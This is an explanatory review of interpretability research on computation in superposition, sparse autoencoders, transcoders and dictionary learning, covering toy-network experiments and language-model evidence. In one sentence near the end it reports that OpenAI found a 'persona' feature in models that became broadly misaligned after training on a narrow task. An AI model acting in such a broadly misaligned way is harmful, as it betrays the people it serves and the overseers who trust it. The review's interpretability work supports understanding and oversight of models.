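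Mixing changes the limit because, for positive inputs, the correct outputs form the matrix I + M, which stretches some directions and shrinks others. The network can reproduce the 50 most stretched directions, and the ones it leaves out contribute less to the loss than before. By a rough estimate for a network that doesn't respond to negative inputs, the loss can fall to about 0.06. By the same estimate, the best size for the entries of M is 0.02 to 0.03, close to where Bhagat and colleagues found the lowest loss. On this account, the network beats the baseline by approximating one linear map on positive inputs, not by computing 100 separate ReLUs.

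The argument requires the outputs to be linear in the neurons' activations. The limit doesn't apply to the 2022 absolute-value network, because every output had its own ReLU, which could remove negative leakage. This may be why squared error was enough to produce sharing in that network.

### Training on the fourth power of the error

In *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) changed the loss to the average fourth power of the error, an idea that came from Lucius Bushnaq. The paper partly reverses the earlier refutation, and Heimersheim was an author of both that refutation and the original claim. The new network has no residual connection, which sets M to zero, and its 50 neurons act directly on the 100 features. Each feature is active on 2% of inputs, so on average two are active at once.

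Raising errors to the fourth power makes large ones count much more than small ones. The table gives an idealised comparison for a single active feature with a value of 1. The sharing network returns 0.81, the average response that Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim measured, instead of the correct 1. The limit on the rank then implies that, if the leakage is spread evenly, it is at least about 0.08 in each of the other 99 outputs.

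| Solution | Total squared error | Total fourth-power error |
|---|---|---|
| Naive, averaged over computed and ignored functions | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Sharing, with evenly spread leakage | 0.69 | 0.006 |

The sharing network is worse than the naive solution by the first measure but almost 90 times better by the second, fourth-power loss. The trained network's advantage over the naive solution in fourth-power loss was smaller, a factor of about 28. In practice, leakage is uneven and more than one feature is often active.

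The trained network computed all 100 functions about equally well. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim measured each function's squared error on inputs where its feature is positive, then divided the standard deviation of the 100 errors by their mean. This ratio is 1 if half the errors are zero and the other half are equal. Training on squared error gave 0.999, which corresponds to the naive solution. Loss exponents of 2.5, 3, 4, 6 and 8 all gave ratios between 0.028 and 0.046, varying by at most 0.003 across ten training runs, so the result is not specific to the fourth power.

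Higher exponents give more weight to the largest error, and in the limit only the largest error counts. Raising the exponent therefore brings the loss closer to the worst-case standard that Hänni and colleagues use in their proofs.

### How the network shares its neurons

The input weights of the new network fall into two groups, one around 0.34 and the other around −0.02. Each feature has large positive weights to 5 to 7 of the 50 neurons, which form its codeword, and each neuron belongs to the codewords of 10 to 12 features. When a feature is active and positive, the neurons in its codeword fire and the small negative weights keep the others at zero. The output weights are close to a scaled pseudoinverse of the input weights, which is the best linear approximation to an inverse.

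Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim used a swap test to check whether the codewords determine the outputs. They took the activations that one feature produces and moved them to the neurons in a second feature's codeword. For every pair of features with equally long codewords, the largest output then belonged to the second feature. This suggests that the set of neurons that fire determines which output is largest, regardless of the exact strength of each one. Because the test intervenes on the activations, it is stronger evidence than a probe.

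They also tried to describe the whole network using its codewords and three numbers: one weight for neurons in the codeword, one for all other neurons, and a scale for the outputs. In the table, the trained network's loss is 1.

| Network | Fourth-power loss |
|---|---|
| Trained codewords, three numbers | 1.13 |
| Designed codewords of 5 neurons, overlaps reduced | 1.12 |
| Random codewords of 5 neurons | 1.90 |
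| Half the functions exact, constant output for the rest | 26 |
| Half the functions exact, rest ignored | 28 |
| Random network | 56 |

The designed codewords do as well as the learned ones, so the choice of codewords doesn't seem to matter much as long as they overlap little. Weights within a codeword vary in size, and making them all equal raises the loss. Neurons that belong to more codewords tend to have smaller weights, which accounts for about two thirds of the variation, but the rest is unexplained.

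These results are the clearest evidence so far that training can produce computation in superposition. The solution resembles the random sparse codes that Hänni and colleagues proposed for ANDs. Shi and colleagues point out that only the general pattern is similar, because the network computes ReLUs of continuous values and has no error correction. It also has only one layer, and every feature has its own input and output. A version with 1,000 features, 500 neurons and a 500-dimensional embedding again spread its errors evenly, with a ratio of 0.06, but Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim did not check whether it uses codewords.

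*Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) describes the dispute as one about which kind of read-off a trained network maintains. By this description, the network trained on fourth powers fits the theory well, since a single linear map recovers all 100 functions from its neurons. However, every output is about a fifth too low. Lower outputs also mean less leakage into the many functions that should be zero.

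### Dense circuits for the universal AND

Adam Newgas's *Compressed Computation*, a separate project from the model of the same name, trains networks on the task the theory studies, computing the AND of every pair of Boolean features. The networks take 100 features, exactly three of them active at a time, and usually have 1,000 ReLU neurons. A linear layer reads off the ANDs of all 4,950 pairs. Each feature has its own input, so only the computation is compressed.

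With three active features, 4,656 of these pairs contain no active feature, and small errors on them would dominate an ordinary squared-error loss. Newgas therefore weighted the errors so that pairs with two, one and no active features contribute equally. This reduces the penalty for leakage into false ANDs, much as raising errors to the fourth power does.

The networks learned the task, but each neuron took input from every feature, rather than from a sparse random subset as in the first universal AND construction. Each neuron's input weights were about 0.1 for three quarters of the features and about −0.25 for the rest, with no visible pattern in which features got which weight.

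To see how this computes an AND, sort the neurons by their weights for features 1 and 2. Neurons in class A have positive weights for both, B₁ only for feature 1, B₂ only for feature 2, and C for neither. With a bias of 0.05 and no other active features, their outputs are:

| Active features | A | B₁ | B₂ | C | 4(A + C − B₁ − B₂) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |
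| 1 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The last column is the AND. A third active feature adds noise, which the read-off reduces by averaging over all the neurons in each class. Of 1,000 neurons, about 560 are in class A and about 60 are in class C.

Newgas estimates that the variance of this error is of order k²/d, compared with k/(√d·(log m)²) for the sparse construction. Dense weights should therefore be more accurate when k is below about √d/(log m)². In the dense network, each read-off picks up more noise but averages over many more neurons. Weight decay, a penalty on the sum of squared weights, also favours dense circuits, because spreading a connection over many neurons reduces this sum. The networks stayed dense even when they had enough neurons for each AND to have its own neuron.

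At this size, connection density does not sharply distinguish this solution from the sparse construction. With m = 100 and d = 1,000, the formula (log m)²/√d gives a connection probability of 0.67, so the sparse construction would also connect each neuron to most features. The negative weights are the clearer difference.

The learned circuit is closer to the random-weight layer of Hänni and colleagues, which uses the same pattern of signs in its read-off. When Newgas froze the first layer at random values and trained only the read-off, the read-off weights showed a similar pattern. Training the first layer reduced the loss by only a constant factor. Newgas therefore suggests, as an alternative explanation, that storing sparse features in sufficiently random directions already makes Boolean functions of them readable, with some error. If so, these networks show that training can find useful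 read-offs, but they are weak evidence that training produces a layer specialized for computing in superposition.

The circuit also depends on sparsity. With ten or more active features, some networks returned a linear output, roughly 0.4 times the sum of the two features, and others hardly changed their first layer during training.

Newgas uses the same four classes to explain why Marks's probes might learn single features rather than XORs. Reading feature 1 from the classes requires weights of at most 4, but reading its XOR with feature 2 requires weights of up to 13.3. Most ways of training a probe penalise large weights, so they favour the single feature.

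### Learned Bloom filters

A Bloom filter is a compact way to store a set. Each possible item is assigned a few random positions in a row of zeros, and adding the item changes those positions to 1. An item tests as present if all its positions are 1. Every item in the set passes this test, but an absent item gives a false positive if the items in the set happen to cover all its positions.

Gibson (2026), in *Neural Networks Learn Bloom Filters*, found a similar result in a small ReLU network. The network receives a sum of token embeddings with random positive weights, and there are many more possible tokens than residual stream dimensions. It has to give equal probability to the tokens in the sum and none to the others. A purely linear network can't do this, because the output shouldn't depend on the size of each token's weight.

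Gibson's construction gives each token a random set of positions and has three steps:

1. Add up the given tokens' position vectors, each multiplied by its weight. Every position that belongs to at least one of these tokens is now positive.
2. Use the ReLU neurons to cut all positive values down to the same level.
3. For each token, add up the values at its positions. The sum reaches its maximum only if all of them are covered.

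The trained network has the same structure. Its input weights fall into two groups, which give every token a binary pattern of positions. The negative weights Gibson examined in the other matrix are exactly where this pattern predicts. The network also makes the same kind of error as a Bloom filter. On rare inputs, one extra token received about the same probability as the correct ones. In the sample Gibson inspected, this happened only when the correct tokens covered all of the extra token's positions.

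The standard formula for Bloom filters shows why this is efficient. With k tokens out of m, about 1.44·k·log₂(m/δ) positions keep the chance of any false positive below roughly δ. For 20 tokens out of a million and a 1% chance of failure, this is about 770 positions. Cutting that chance to 0.1% takes only about 100 more. A linear read-off has some interference on almost every input, and halving it takes four times the width. The Bloom filter usually makes no error but occasionally makes a large one, so it doesn't meet a standard that limits the error on every input.

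This task lies between storing and computing. As in recovering stored features, the outputs only identify the inputs and never combine two of them. But each output is a nonlinear function of a continuous value, and the outputs share the neurons that compute these functions. Reducing values to one level resembles the rounding in the error-correction layers of Hänni and colleagues, although here it is part of the task.

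The explanation doesn't account for how nearly equal the probabilities are, and Gibson says there is no evidence that language models use Bloom filters.

### Channels in trained weights

Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025), in *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, asked whether training ever finds anything like an earlier construction by Adler and Shavit, which routes the inputs of each AND through shared output channels. This construction leaves a recognisable pattern in the weight matrix. If a network computes "3 AND 6" this way, features 3 and 6 have positive weights to the same small group of neurons, and other pairs have other groups.

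They trained networks with one hidden layer on Boolean formulas such as

(x₃ AND x₆) OR (x₂ AND x₄) OR (x₇ AND x₉),

and classified each weight only as positive, negative or zero. Patterns of shared positive weights appeared much more often than in random matrices and developed gradually during training. For formulas without negated features, Adler and colleagues could reconstruct the codes and the computation from the weights alone, without running the network.

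They also made the formulas longer while keeping the network the same size. Eventually the network had no room for all the channels' codes, and accuracy broke down. The networks did not appear to switch to another method, which suggests that the networks rely on the channels.

The trained networks differ from the construction in some ways. Their biases are not exactly −1, so they compute a graded, real-valued version of AND. Most also have a single output, which only has to indicate whether any of the ANDs is true. Those networks don't have to make each AND available separately, as the universal AND requires, and an error on one pair matters only if it changes the answer for the whole formula. Adler and colleagues report limited, preliminary results for networks with several outputs.

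### Evidence from language models

Early evidence for shared computation in language models came from compound words. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) trained probes on small groups of neurons in the Pythia models. They found early-layer neurons that each respond to many unrelated word pairs, though a few such neurons together can identify a single pair, such as "social security". Because the embeddings represent single tokens, the model has to compute this feature as an AND of the current word and the one before it. The polysemantic neurons suggest that many such ANDs share a layer.

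This comes closer to showing computation than the usual evidence for superposition, which concerns features at a single point in the network. But like Marks's XOR probes, these probes don't show that the model uses the information they detect. The experiment also didn't establish that the layer computes more word pairs than it has neurons.

*A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025), from Anthropic, studies what happens when features in one layer connect to features in another through far fewer parameters. The strength of such a connection, called a virtual weight, is the product of the first feature's direction, the weight matrices in between and the second feature's read-off vector.

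In the triangle of three features in two dimensions, a neuron that should respond only to feature 1 might use φ₁ as its weight vector. Its virtual weights are then 1 for feature 1 and −1/2 for each of the other two. The −1/2s are interference weights, which exist only because the directions overlap. With 100,000 features in each of two layers, there are 10 billion virtual weights between them, but a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix has only a million parameters to set them.

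Interference weights make it hard to understand a network from its weights alone, because a large virtual weight may be meaningless. Features that are rarely active together can have large interference weights between them that seldom do any harm. Olah, Turner and Conerly say that avoiding interference weights was the main reason Anthropic's researchers turned to attribution graphs, which trace the connections that matter on a single input.

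The 2025 note used toy networks trained to imitate a larger, sparse network, so the correct connections were known. A 2026 follow-up in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread reported what was, to its authors' knowledge, the first interference weight in a trained transformer shown by its effect on the training loss. The method removes one virtual weight at a time and measures the change in loss. A weight is helpful if removing it raises the loss and harmful if removing it lowers the loss. If training could change each virtual weight separately, it should not leave large harmful ones in place, so their presence is evidence that virtual weights share parameters.

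The follow-up also found helpful and harmful weights at every size. A researcher who keeps only the largest virtual weights would keep some harmful ones and miss some that implement important circuits. The Transformer Circuits Thread note uses a separate measure, called effectiveness, which estimates how much a virtual weight affects the function the model computes. This measure identifies some of the interference weights, but not all.

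These measurements involve intervening on the model, so they are better evidence of what it uses than the compound-word probes are. They show interference between connections, which also arises when a network only passes stored features from one layer to the next. They don't measure how many nonlinear functions a layer computes, so they can't establish that a language model computes more such functions than it has neurons.

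*The Anxiety of Influence* (Balogh, 2026) reports that some attention heads in transformers appear to specialise in testing whether a token has appeared before, and compares them to Bloom filters. Gibson's network also learned to test for membership, but an attention head can do this without overlapping codes. To connect the two results, researchers would have to find the codes in the head's weights and show that its errors occur where those codes overlap.

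## What sparse dictionary learning took from the theory

Most researchers who look for superposed features in a language model start from its activations, not its weights. They record millions of activation vectors and learn a dictionary, a set of directions chosen so that a few of them can rebuild each vector. They usually learn the dictionary with a sparse autoencoder (SAE). *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (2026) traces SAEs to work on the superposition hypothesis, in which AI safety researchers borrowed compressed sensing and dictionary learning from applied mathematics.

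The method is older than that hypothesis. *From superposition to sparse codes* (Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues, 2025) lists earlier uses of sparse coding on word vectors. In one from 2015, people had to spot the word that didn't belong in a group. They succeeded 57% of the time with groups from the original vectors and 71% with groups from the sparse code.

### A sparse autoencoder beside basis pursuit

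For an activation vector a with d entries and a dictionary of n directions, a standard SAE works as follows:

1. The encoder multiplies a by an n × d matrix and adds a bias, which gives one number per direction.
2. A sparsity rule sets most of these numbers to zero. The simplest rule is a ReLU. The TopK rule keeps only the k largest. The numbers that result are called latents.
3. The decoder multiplies each direction by its latent and adds up the results.
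4. Training reduces the squared distance between this sum and a. With a ReLU, it also penalises the sum of the latents.

In symbols,

z = ReLU(Wₑa + bₑ), â = W_d z + b_d, loss = |a − â|² + λ(z₁ + … + zₙ).

The columns of W_d are the estimated feature directions, and the rows of Wₑ are the read-off vectors. Designers usually fix the columns of W_d at length 1, because training could otherwise reduce the penalty by shrinking the latents and lengthening the directions.

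The penalty is the quantity that basis pursuit minimises. Basis pursuit takes the directions as given, reproduces the activations exactly and solves a new problem for every input. Sparse coding, the older form of dictionary learning, also learns the directions, alternating between solving for each input's latents and improving the directions. An SAE replaces the solver with an encoder that is trained once and applied to every input. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) therefore defines an SAE as an "amortized" approximation to sparse coding.

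The penalty also shrinks feature activations, an effect statisticians have known about since the 1990s. If one feature is active with value 1 and the SAE estimates it as z, the loss is (1 − z)² + λz, which is smallest at z = 1 − λ/2. With λ = 0.2, the SAE returns 0.9. TopK SAEs avoid this shrinkage because they have no such penalty, and variants such as gated and JumpReLU SAEs also aim to remove it.

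### What the encoder can't recover

An SAE's encoder takes one dot product per feature and applies a simple nonlinearity, so it is much weaker than basis pursuit at recovering the active features. *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt, 2024) proves that if the features outnumber the dimensions, no such encoder can exactly recover every list of up to k active features, for any k of at least 2. This holds even where compressed sensing guarantees that a solver could.

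Suppose an encoder did recover all the features. When features i and j are both active, the number it computes for feature i is the sum of a contribution from i and a contribution from j. Because i may also occur without j, the contribution from i must equal the feature's value by itself, so the contribution from j must be zero. The same is true of every pair, so the m × m matrix of contributions is zero off its diagonal and has rank m. But all the contributions pass through d dimensions, which limits the rank to d.

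The triangle of three features in two dimensions fails in this way because, when two features are active, its ReLU read-off returns each at half strength. A TopK rule doesn't help, because the values it keeps would also have to be exact.

The theorem shows that the gap is not zero but does not give its size. It also covers every possible input, while earlier proofs in favour of one-layer encoders, as O'Neill and colleagues point out, assume random inputs and guarantee success on most of them.

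To measure the gap, O'Neill and colleagues generated data from 16 known features in 8 dimensions, with 3 active at a time. They scored each method by how strongly its latents correlated with the true feature values. When the methods had to learn both the directions and the latents, sparse coding scored over 10% higher than the SAE. An encoder with a hidden layer was only slightly better than the SAE at recovering the values, but about 10% better at recovering the directions. In a larger test, with 1,000 features in 200 dimensions and 20 active at a time, they trained the encoders directly on the true values. The SAE fell further behind the encoders with a hidden layer than it had in the small version of that test. Sparse coding had a smaller lead over the SAE when some features were much more common than others.

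They then trained three dictionaries of 16,896 directions on layer 9 of GPT-2 small, which has 768 dimensions. For 500 directions from each dictionary, the language model GPT-4o wrote a description based on the inputs that activated the direction most. A second copy of GPT-4o used the description to predict which new examples would activate the direction. The last column gives the median F1 score of these predictions, a measure of accuracy where 1 is perfect.

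| Encoder | Reconstruction error | Active directions per input | Directions never active | Description score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE | 0.061 | 35.7 | 11% | about 0.6 |
| One hidden layer | 0.055 | 31.1 | 22% | 0.83 |
| Iterative solver, 100 steps | 0.070 | about 18.6 | 0% | about 0.6 |

The theory predicts a large advantage for a solver at this layer. With 35.7 active features and known, random directions, Donoho and Tanner's formula implies that basis pursuit needs about 550 dimensions to succeed on every input. Vompa's bound for linear decoding requires about 4,300 just to keep errors below 1/2 on most inputs. Yet the iterative solver's directions were no easier to describe than the SAE's. O'Neill and colleagues suspect that they trained the solver poorly. The solver also used about half as many directions per input, so the reconstruction errors aren't directly comparable. The encoder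 with a hidden layer produced much better descriptions, but O'Neill and colleagues couldn't explain why. The synthetic experiments therefore support the theory better than the experiment on a real model does.

### Matching pursuit and other solvers

Matching pursuit is an alternative to basis pursuit that takes less computation. It finds the direction with the largest dot product with the activations, subtracts that direction's contribution, and repeats the search on what remains. In the triangle with features 1 and 2 active, it first assigns 1/2 to feature 1. The remainder has a dot product of 3/4 with feature 2's direction, so the second step assigns 3/4 to feature 2. Two more steps raise the estimates to 7/8 for feature 1 and 15/16 for feature 2, and further steps bring both closer to the correct value of 1.

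Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025) built this procedure into an SAE in *From Flat to Hierarchical*. Their encoder runs a fixed number of steps, so at most that many latents can be active. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) contrasts the same design with "shallow" SAEs, which have to find all the latents in one pass.

Costa and colleagues mainly wanted to recover hierarchies of features, rather than to close the gap that O'Neill and colleagues had proved. In these hierarchies, directions at different levels are perpendicular, but directions at the same level may overlap. Their method suits this structure because the remainder after each step is perpendicular to the direction just chosen. The method can also find features that depend nonlinearly on the activations, which a one-pass encoder would miss.

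Practitioners have mostly kept the one-pass encoder. OpenAI used one for its dictionary of 16 million directions for GPT-4, and Google DeepMind used them for its public Gemma Scope collection. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, which appeared in October 2026, still uses TopK SAEs. An obvious reason is that matching pursuit takes more computation, since every step compares the remainder with the whole dictionary. In 2024, Google DeepMind's team tried a compromise that keeps the directions of a trained SAE but finds the latents with a solver.

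There was also a principled objection that a powerful solver might find features the network itself can't use, because the next layer reads features with linear maps and simple nonlinearities. O'Neill and colleagues consider this view too restrictive because many layers of computation produced the activations. But the storage theorems give the objection some support, since activations can contain features that a solver can recover and a linear read-off can't.

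The gap may also be smaller when the directions suit the encoder. In *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition*, Liu, Issa and colleagues (2026) trained the compression into d dimensions together with a TopK encoder that recovers the features. They used the recovered features of one network to predict the activations of another that had learned to compress the same features differently. The predictions were almost perfect as long as d was above k ln(m/k), the threshold from compressed sensing. This is consistent with the theorem because they measured average accuracy, which small errors barely affect. Real networks also learn their directions together with the layers that read them, so random directions may make the one-pass encoder look worse than it is.

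### How many directions to learn

The most direct use of the storage theorems would be to choose n, the size of the dictionary. For GPT-2 small, with 768 dimensions and 35.7 active features, three versions of the compressed sensing bound give very different limits on the number of features:

| Version of the bound | Most features that fit |
|---|---|
| k ln(m/k), without constants | about 80 billion |
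| Donoho and Tanner, most inputs | about 36 million |
| Donoho and Tanner, every input | about 71,000 |

The number of active features is just as uncertain, because it comes from the SAE. Using the 18.6 active directions that the iterative solver found in the same layer raises the last figure to about 2.7 million. Klindt and colleagues plot the first version, without its constants, for the widths of several well-known models. These are all upper limits, so even the right one wouldn't give the number of features in a network.

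The theory supports using more directions than dimensions but doesn't determine how many. In practice, researchers choose round multiples of the layer width or powers of two, and go as high as their computing resources allow. O'Neill and colleagues used 16,896 directions, which is 22 times the width of GPT-2 small. OpenAI's researchers measured how reconstruction error falls as dictionaries grow and used the curves to plan larger ones. Anthropic's largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet had 34 million directions.

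*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* recommends raising the number of active latents along with the size of the dictionary. Its SAEs range from 512 latents with 32 active to 131,072 with 128 active.

### Random directions and structured ones

The theorems mostly use random directions, which carry no information about how features relate, but directions in trained dictionaries can reflect these relations. Near the direction for the Golden Gate Bridge, Anthropic's researchers found directions for other places in San Francisco, such as Alcatraz and the Presidio. Shi and colleagues describe experiments by Engels and colleagues, who found that language models arrange the days of the week, the months and the years in circles. Altering the activations in the plane of such a circle changed the model's answers on two tasks, so the model uses at least some of this structure.

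Jake Mendel argued in 2024 that such geometry lies outside the superposition hypothesis. The hypothesis explains how many directions fit into a space, but not why Monday should lie between Sunday and Tuesday. If the network computes with the circle, a list of seven separate features leaves out part of how it works. Mendel thought researchers might have to add new concepts to the hypothesis or replace it, and he recommended more work on both toy models and large networks.

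In the toy models of 2022, features that appeared together already tended to be arranged differently from features that never did, but this structure was less organised than that of a calendar.

*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* offers a less radical explanation for the clusters. It suggests that a dictionary with too few directions, or too few active at a time, learns mixtures ("molecules") of the true features ("atoms"). The directions for Alcatraz and the Presidio would then overlap because both include a more general San Francisco atom. If so, the overlap should disappear in a larger dictionary.

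One test used dictionaries trained on Gemini Embedding 2, a model that turns a text into a vector of 3,072 numbers. Among 22 directions for words that begin with "a" and a particular second letter, the median cosine similarity was 0.144 in a dictionary of 32,768 directions and 0.008 in one of 131,072. Two random directions in this space typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.018 in magnitude, so the larger dictionary's directions look close to random. But the test covered only one family of features, and the larger dictionary also had twice as many active latents.

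The circles are harder to explain away. The paper argues that they can arise when nearby features are often active together, even if their directions are unrelated. A path from Monday to Tuesday then passes through points where both features are partly active. Shi and colleagues consider the interpretation of the circles contested. Even if Mendel's examples reduce to separate atoms, the theorems don't explain why those atoms are active together in a regular pattern.

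### Descriptions, probes and use

Hänni and colleagues warn that a network may never use its readable features. The warning applies to SAEs too, but the usual evaluations don't test for this. The description score in O'Neill and colleagues' experiment measures whether someone can predict when a direction is active, so a direction could score perfectly even if it had no effect on the model's output.

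Descriptions can also make meaningless directions look good. Shi and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment in which the inputs that most activated a random direction shared a coherent theme about as often as the inputs that most activated a trained neuron. They also cite a 2026 test by Korznikov and colleagues of SAEs whose directions could barely move from their random starting points. These SAEs scored nearly as well as fully trained ones on several common evaluations.

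Even a clearly detected feature may have little effect on a model's performance. Gurnee and colleagues found neurons in the Pythia models that respond to French text. Shi and colleagues report that removing one such neuron raised the loss by 8% in a model with 70 million parameters, but by only 0.2% in one with 6.9 billion. The larger model presumably spreads the information over other neurons.

Many SAE papers test whether the model uses a direction, for example by removing or strengthening it. These interventions are older than the theorem on random layers, which did more to explain why they are needed than to change how researchers do them.

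### From autoencoders to transcoders

An SAE describes the activations at one point in the network, whereas the theory of computation in superposition is about the step between two such points. A transcoder describes that step. It has the same parts as an SAE, but it takes the input of an MLP layer and learns to predict the layer's output:

MLP(a) ≈ W_d ReLU(Wₑa + bₑ) + b_d.

This replaces the layer's dense computation with a wider one in which few latents are active. Each latent has a read-off vector that determines what it responds to and a direction in which it writes.

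Jacob Dunefsky, Philippe Chlenski and Neel Nanda developed transcoders for language models in 2024 to trace circuits through MLP layers. The features an SAE finds there usually combine very many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity, so tracing a feature back to its causes produces either an enormous circuit or an explanation that is valid for only one input. Each transcoder latent has just one nonlinearity, so researchers can calculate connections directly from the weights.

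This motive agrees with the theory but doesn't come from its theorems. Superposition had a clearer influence on attribution graphs, which Anthropic's researchers adopted mainly to avoid interference weights. These graphs use transcoder latents as nodes and add separate nodes for the transcoders' errors, so that the part of the computation the transcoders miss stays visible.

A limitation of the approach is that neither the sparsity penalty nor the limit on the number of latents depends on which functions the later layers use. In the example universal AND layer, with 1,000 features and 10,000 neurons, an input with two active features activates about 25 neurons but makes only one AND true. A transcoder with 499,500 latents, one for each pair of features, could describe the layer with one active latent per input. A transcoder with 10,000 latents could copy the neurons, with about 25 active.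 The sparsity penalty favours the first description, and the limit on the number of latents favours the second.

### Whether there is one right dictionary

SAE dictionaries that fit the same activations often contain different features, though they should match if SAEs reveal the network's own features. In 2025, Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained SAEs with 131,072 latents on the same layer of Llama 3 8B and the same data, changing only the random starting point, and found that only about 30% of the features were shared.

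Classical theorems on sparse coding give more reason for optimism. They show that if every activation is a sum of few directions and the inputs are varied enough, only one dictionary of the right size and sparsity fits, apart from the order and scale of its directions. Klindt and colleagues combine this with a theorem by Reizinger and colleagues, which shows that under certain assumptions, the activations of a network trained to classify objects are a linear function of the properties that generated its inputs. Sparse coding could then undo that linear function. Klindt and colleagues suggest that SAEs learn different dictionaries in practice because their encoders and training are imperfect.

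Klindt and colleagues acknowledge that some assumptions of the two theorems conflict. The result on classifiers assumes as many properties as dimensions, which excludes superposition. It also assumes dense properties, whereas sparse coding needs sparse ones. They presented the argument again in *A unifying framework from neural superposition to sparse interpretable codes* (*Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2026), whose abstract still lists open problems where the fields meet.

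*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* strengthens the classical result by allowing the dictionaries being compared to differ in size. Suppose every activation is a sum of at most k of m atoms, the inputs include every combination of k atoms in sufficiently varied strengths, and a technical condition like the restricted isometry property holds. Then no other dictionary can reproduce all activations with fewer than k directions per input, and any dictionary with fewer than m directions needs at least 2k of them on some inputs.

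The paper illustrates this with words. Someone who always sees a tree beside a sidewalk might save a word by inventing "sidewalktree". But to describe a tree on its own, they would need both "sidewalktree" and a word for "no sidewalk", when "tree" would have been enough.

Real dictionaries are probably too small to hold every atom, so a second theorem covers smaller dictionaries. If atoms are ranked by how often they are active, a dictionary of size n is guaranteed to recover each atom that is sufficiently common compared with all the atoms ranked below n combined. This guarantee is weak, because if the frequency of the ith atom falls like 1/i², the number of guaranteed atoms grows only like √n, which is about 360 for 131,072 directions, ignoring constants. Simulated SAEs recovered many more atoms than the theorem guarantees.

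The theorem led to three predictions, which the paper tested on Gemini Embedding 2 and another embedding model, Llama-Embed-Nemotron-8B:

- Common features should persist in larger dictionaries. About 70% of the directions in a dictionary of 4,096 had a match, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, in every one of the five larger dictionaries.
- Dictionaries trained on different texts should share features. Between 26% and 59% of the directions matched, compared with at most 15% for principal components.
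- Large dictionaries should contain both general features and their special cases. For three hierarchies, including places and biological species, SAEs with 65,536 or 131,072 directions recovered each level best.

The third prediction relates to the problem of feature splitting, where a general feature in a small dictionary splits into narrower ones in a larger dictionary. The table shows what share of the texts with each prefix activated the direction for "words that begin with *a*" in the Gemini dictionaries.

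| Dictionary size | "ab" | "ap" | "as" | Separate directions for these prefixes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 96% | 88% | 99% | no |
| 2,048 | 24% | 34% | 39% | yes |
| 131,072 | 95% | 93% | 98% | yes |

The general feature breaks up in the medium-sized dictionary and returns in the large one. When the smaller dictionaries had as many active latents as the largest, the dip disappeared, so the main cause may be too strict a limit on active latents.

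The sparsity rule causes splitting even without superposition. Suppose a general feature and a special case are active together, both with value 1, and their directions are perpendicular, so they don't interfere. Separate latents add 1 + 1 = 2 to the sum that the loss penalises, while a single latent for the mixture adds only √2, or about 1.41. Under a TopK rule, the single latent also takes up one place instead of two.

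These results make the existence of stable features more plausible, but the paper tested only embedding models, not the internal activations of models that generate text. It treats the largest dictionary's directions as stand-ins for atoms when it analyses smaller dictionaries, so it can't show that those directions are the true atoms. The theorem also requires an error within a constant factor of the best possible. For a dictionary that holds every atom, the best possible error is zero, and O'Neill and colleagues proved that a one-pass encoder can't reach it.

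Other theoretical results are less encouraging. Cui and colleagues, cited by Shi and colleagues, solved the SAE training problem exactly in simplified settings and found that the solution matches the true features only when those features are extremely sparse. Tang and colleagues found that the objectives of both SAEs and transcoders can have several equally good solutions.

### The reassessment of 2025

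In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it was giving SAE research lower priority. The team had tested whether SAEs help detect harmful intent in users' requests, including requests unlike those in the training data. Linear probes trained directly on the activations worked almost perfectly. Probes that could use only SAE latents did worse, and training the SAEs on chat data closed only about half the gap. The team also noted that SAEs missed some concepts, that some latents failed to activate when they should have, and that some general features were absorbed into narrower ones. It thought the field had invested too much in SAEs, but it kept them as one of its tools and found them useful for spotting flaws in datasets.

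Researchers still use SAEs, mainly when they don't know what to look for. A 2025 paper by some of the researchers behind the atomic theory recommends SAEs for discovering unknown concepts but not for acting on known ones. That year, OpenAI researchers used an SAE to find a "persona" feature in models that had become broadly misaligned after training on a narrow task. Google DeepMind released a second Gemma Scope collection in December 2025, with both SAEs and transcoders.

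The theory predicted only some of the problems with sparse dictionary learning. The toy models of 2022, in which networks dropped the least important features first, imply that a limited dictionary will leave out rare features. Statisticians had described shrinkage long before anyone trained an SAE on a language model. Researchers saw features split and merge in trained dictionaries before anyone explained this in terms of atoms and molecules. The classical uniqueness theorems, applied without regard to their assumptions, wrongly suggested that training from different random starting points would yield the same features.

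The encoder gap can't be the whole reason why SAEs lost to linear probes, even though O'Neill and colleagues published their proof four months before the announcement and so might seem to have predicted the result. A linear probe also takes a single dot product with the activations, so it is no stronger a decoder than the SAE's encoder. The probe had the advantage of learning its read-off vector from labelled examples of harmful intent, whereas the SAE had learned directions for rebuilding activations, and harmful intent need not be one of them.

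## The order of events: which came first, theory or experiment

O'Neill and colleagues published their proof about one-pass encoders shortly before Google DeepMind's team reported disappointing results with sparse autoencoders, but nothing suggests that the proof prompted the experiment. An earlier publication date is therefore not enough to show that a theory led to an experiment. A citation isn't enough either, because researchers also cite work they found after choosing a method.

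A convincing case that theory led an experiment would pass four tests:

1. The theory came first.
2. The experimenters cited it.
3. They gave it as a reason for doing the work.
4. It shaped a design choice, or it predicted a result before anyone had seen it.

The fourth test is the hardest to pass, because a general idea can motivate an experiment without any theorem affecting how researchers carry it out.

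### The timeline

Sparse coding goes back to a 1996 paper by Bruno Olshausen and David Field. Sanjeev Arora and colleagues later used it to split the vectors of ambiguous words into their separate senses. Elhage and colleagues call Arora's work the earliest reference to superposition in artificial neural networks that they know of.

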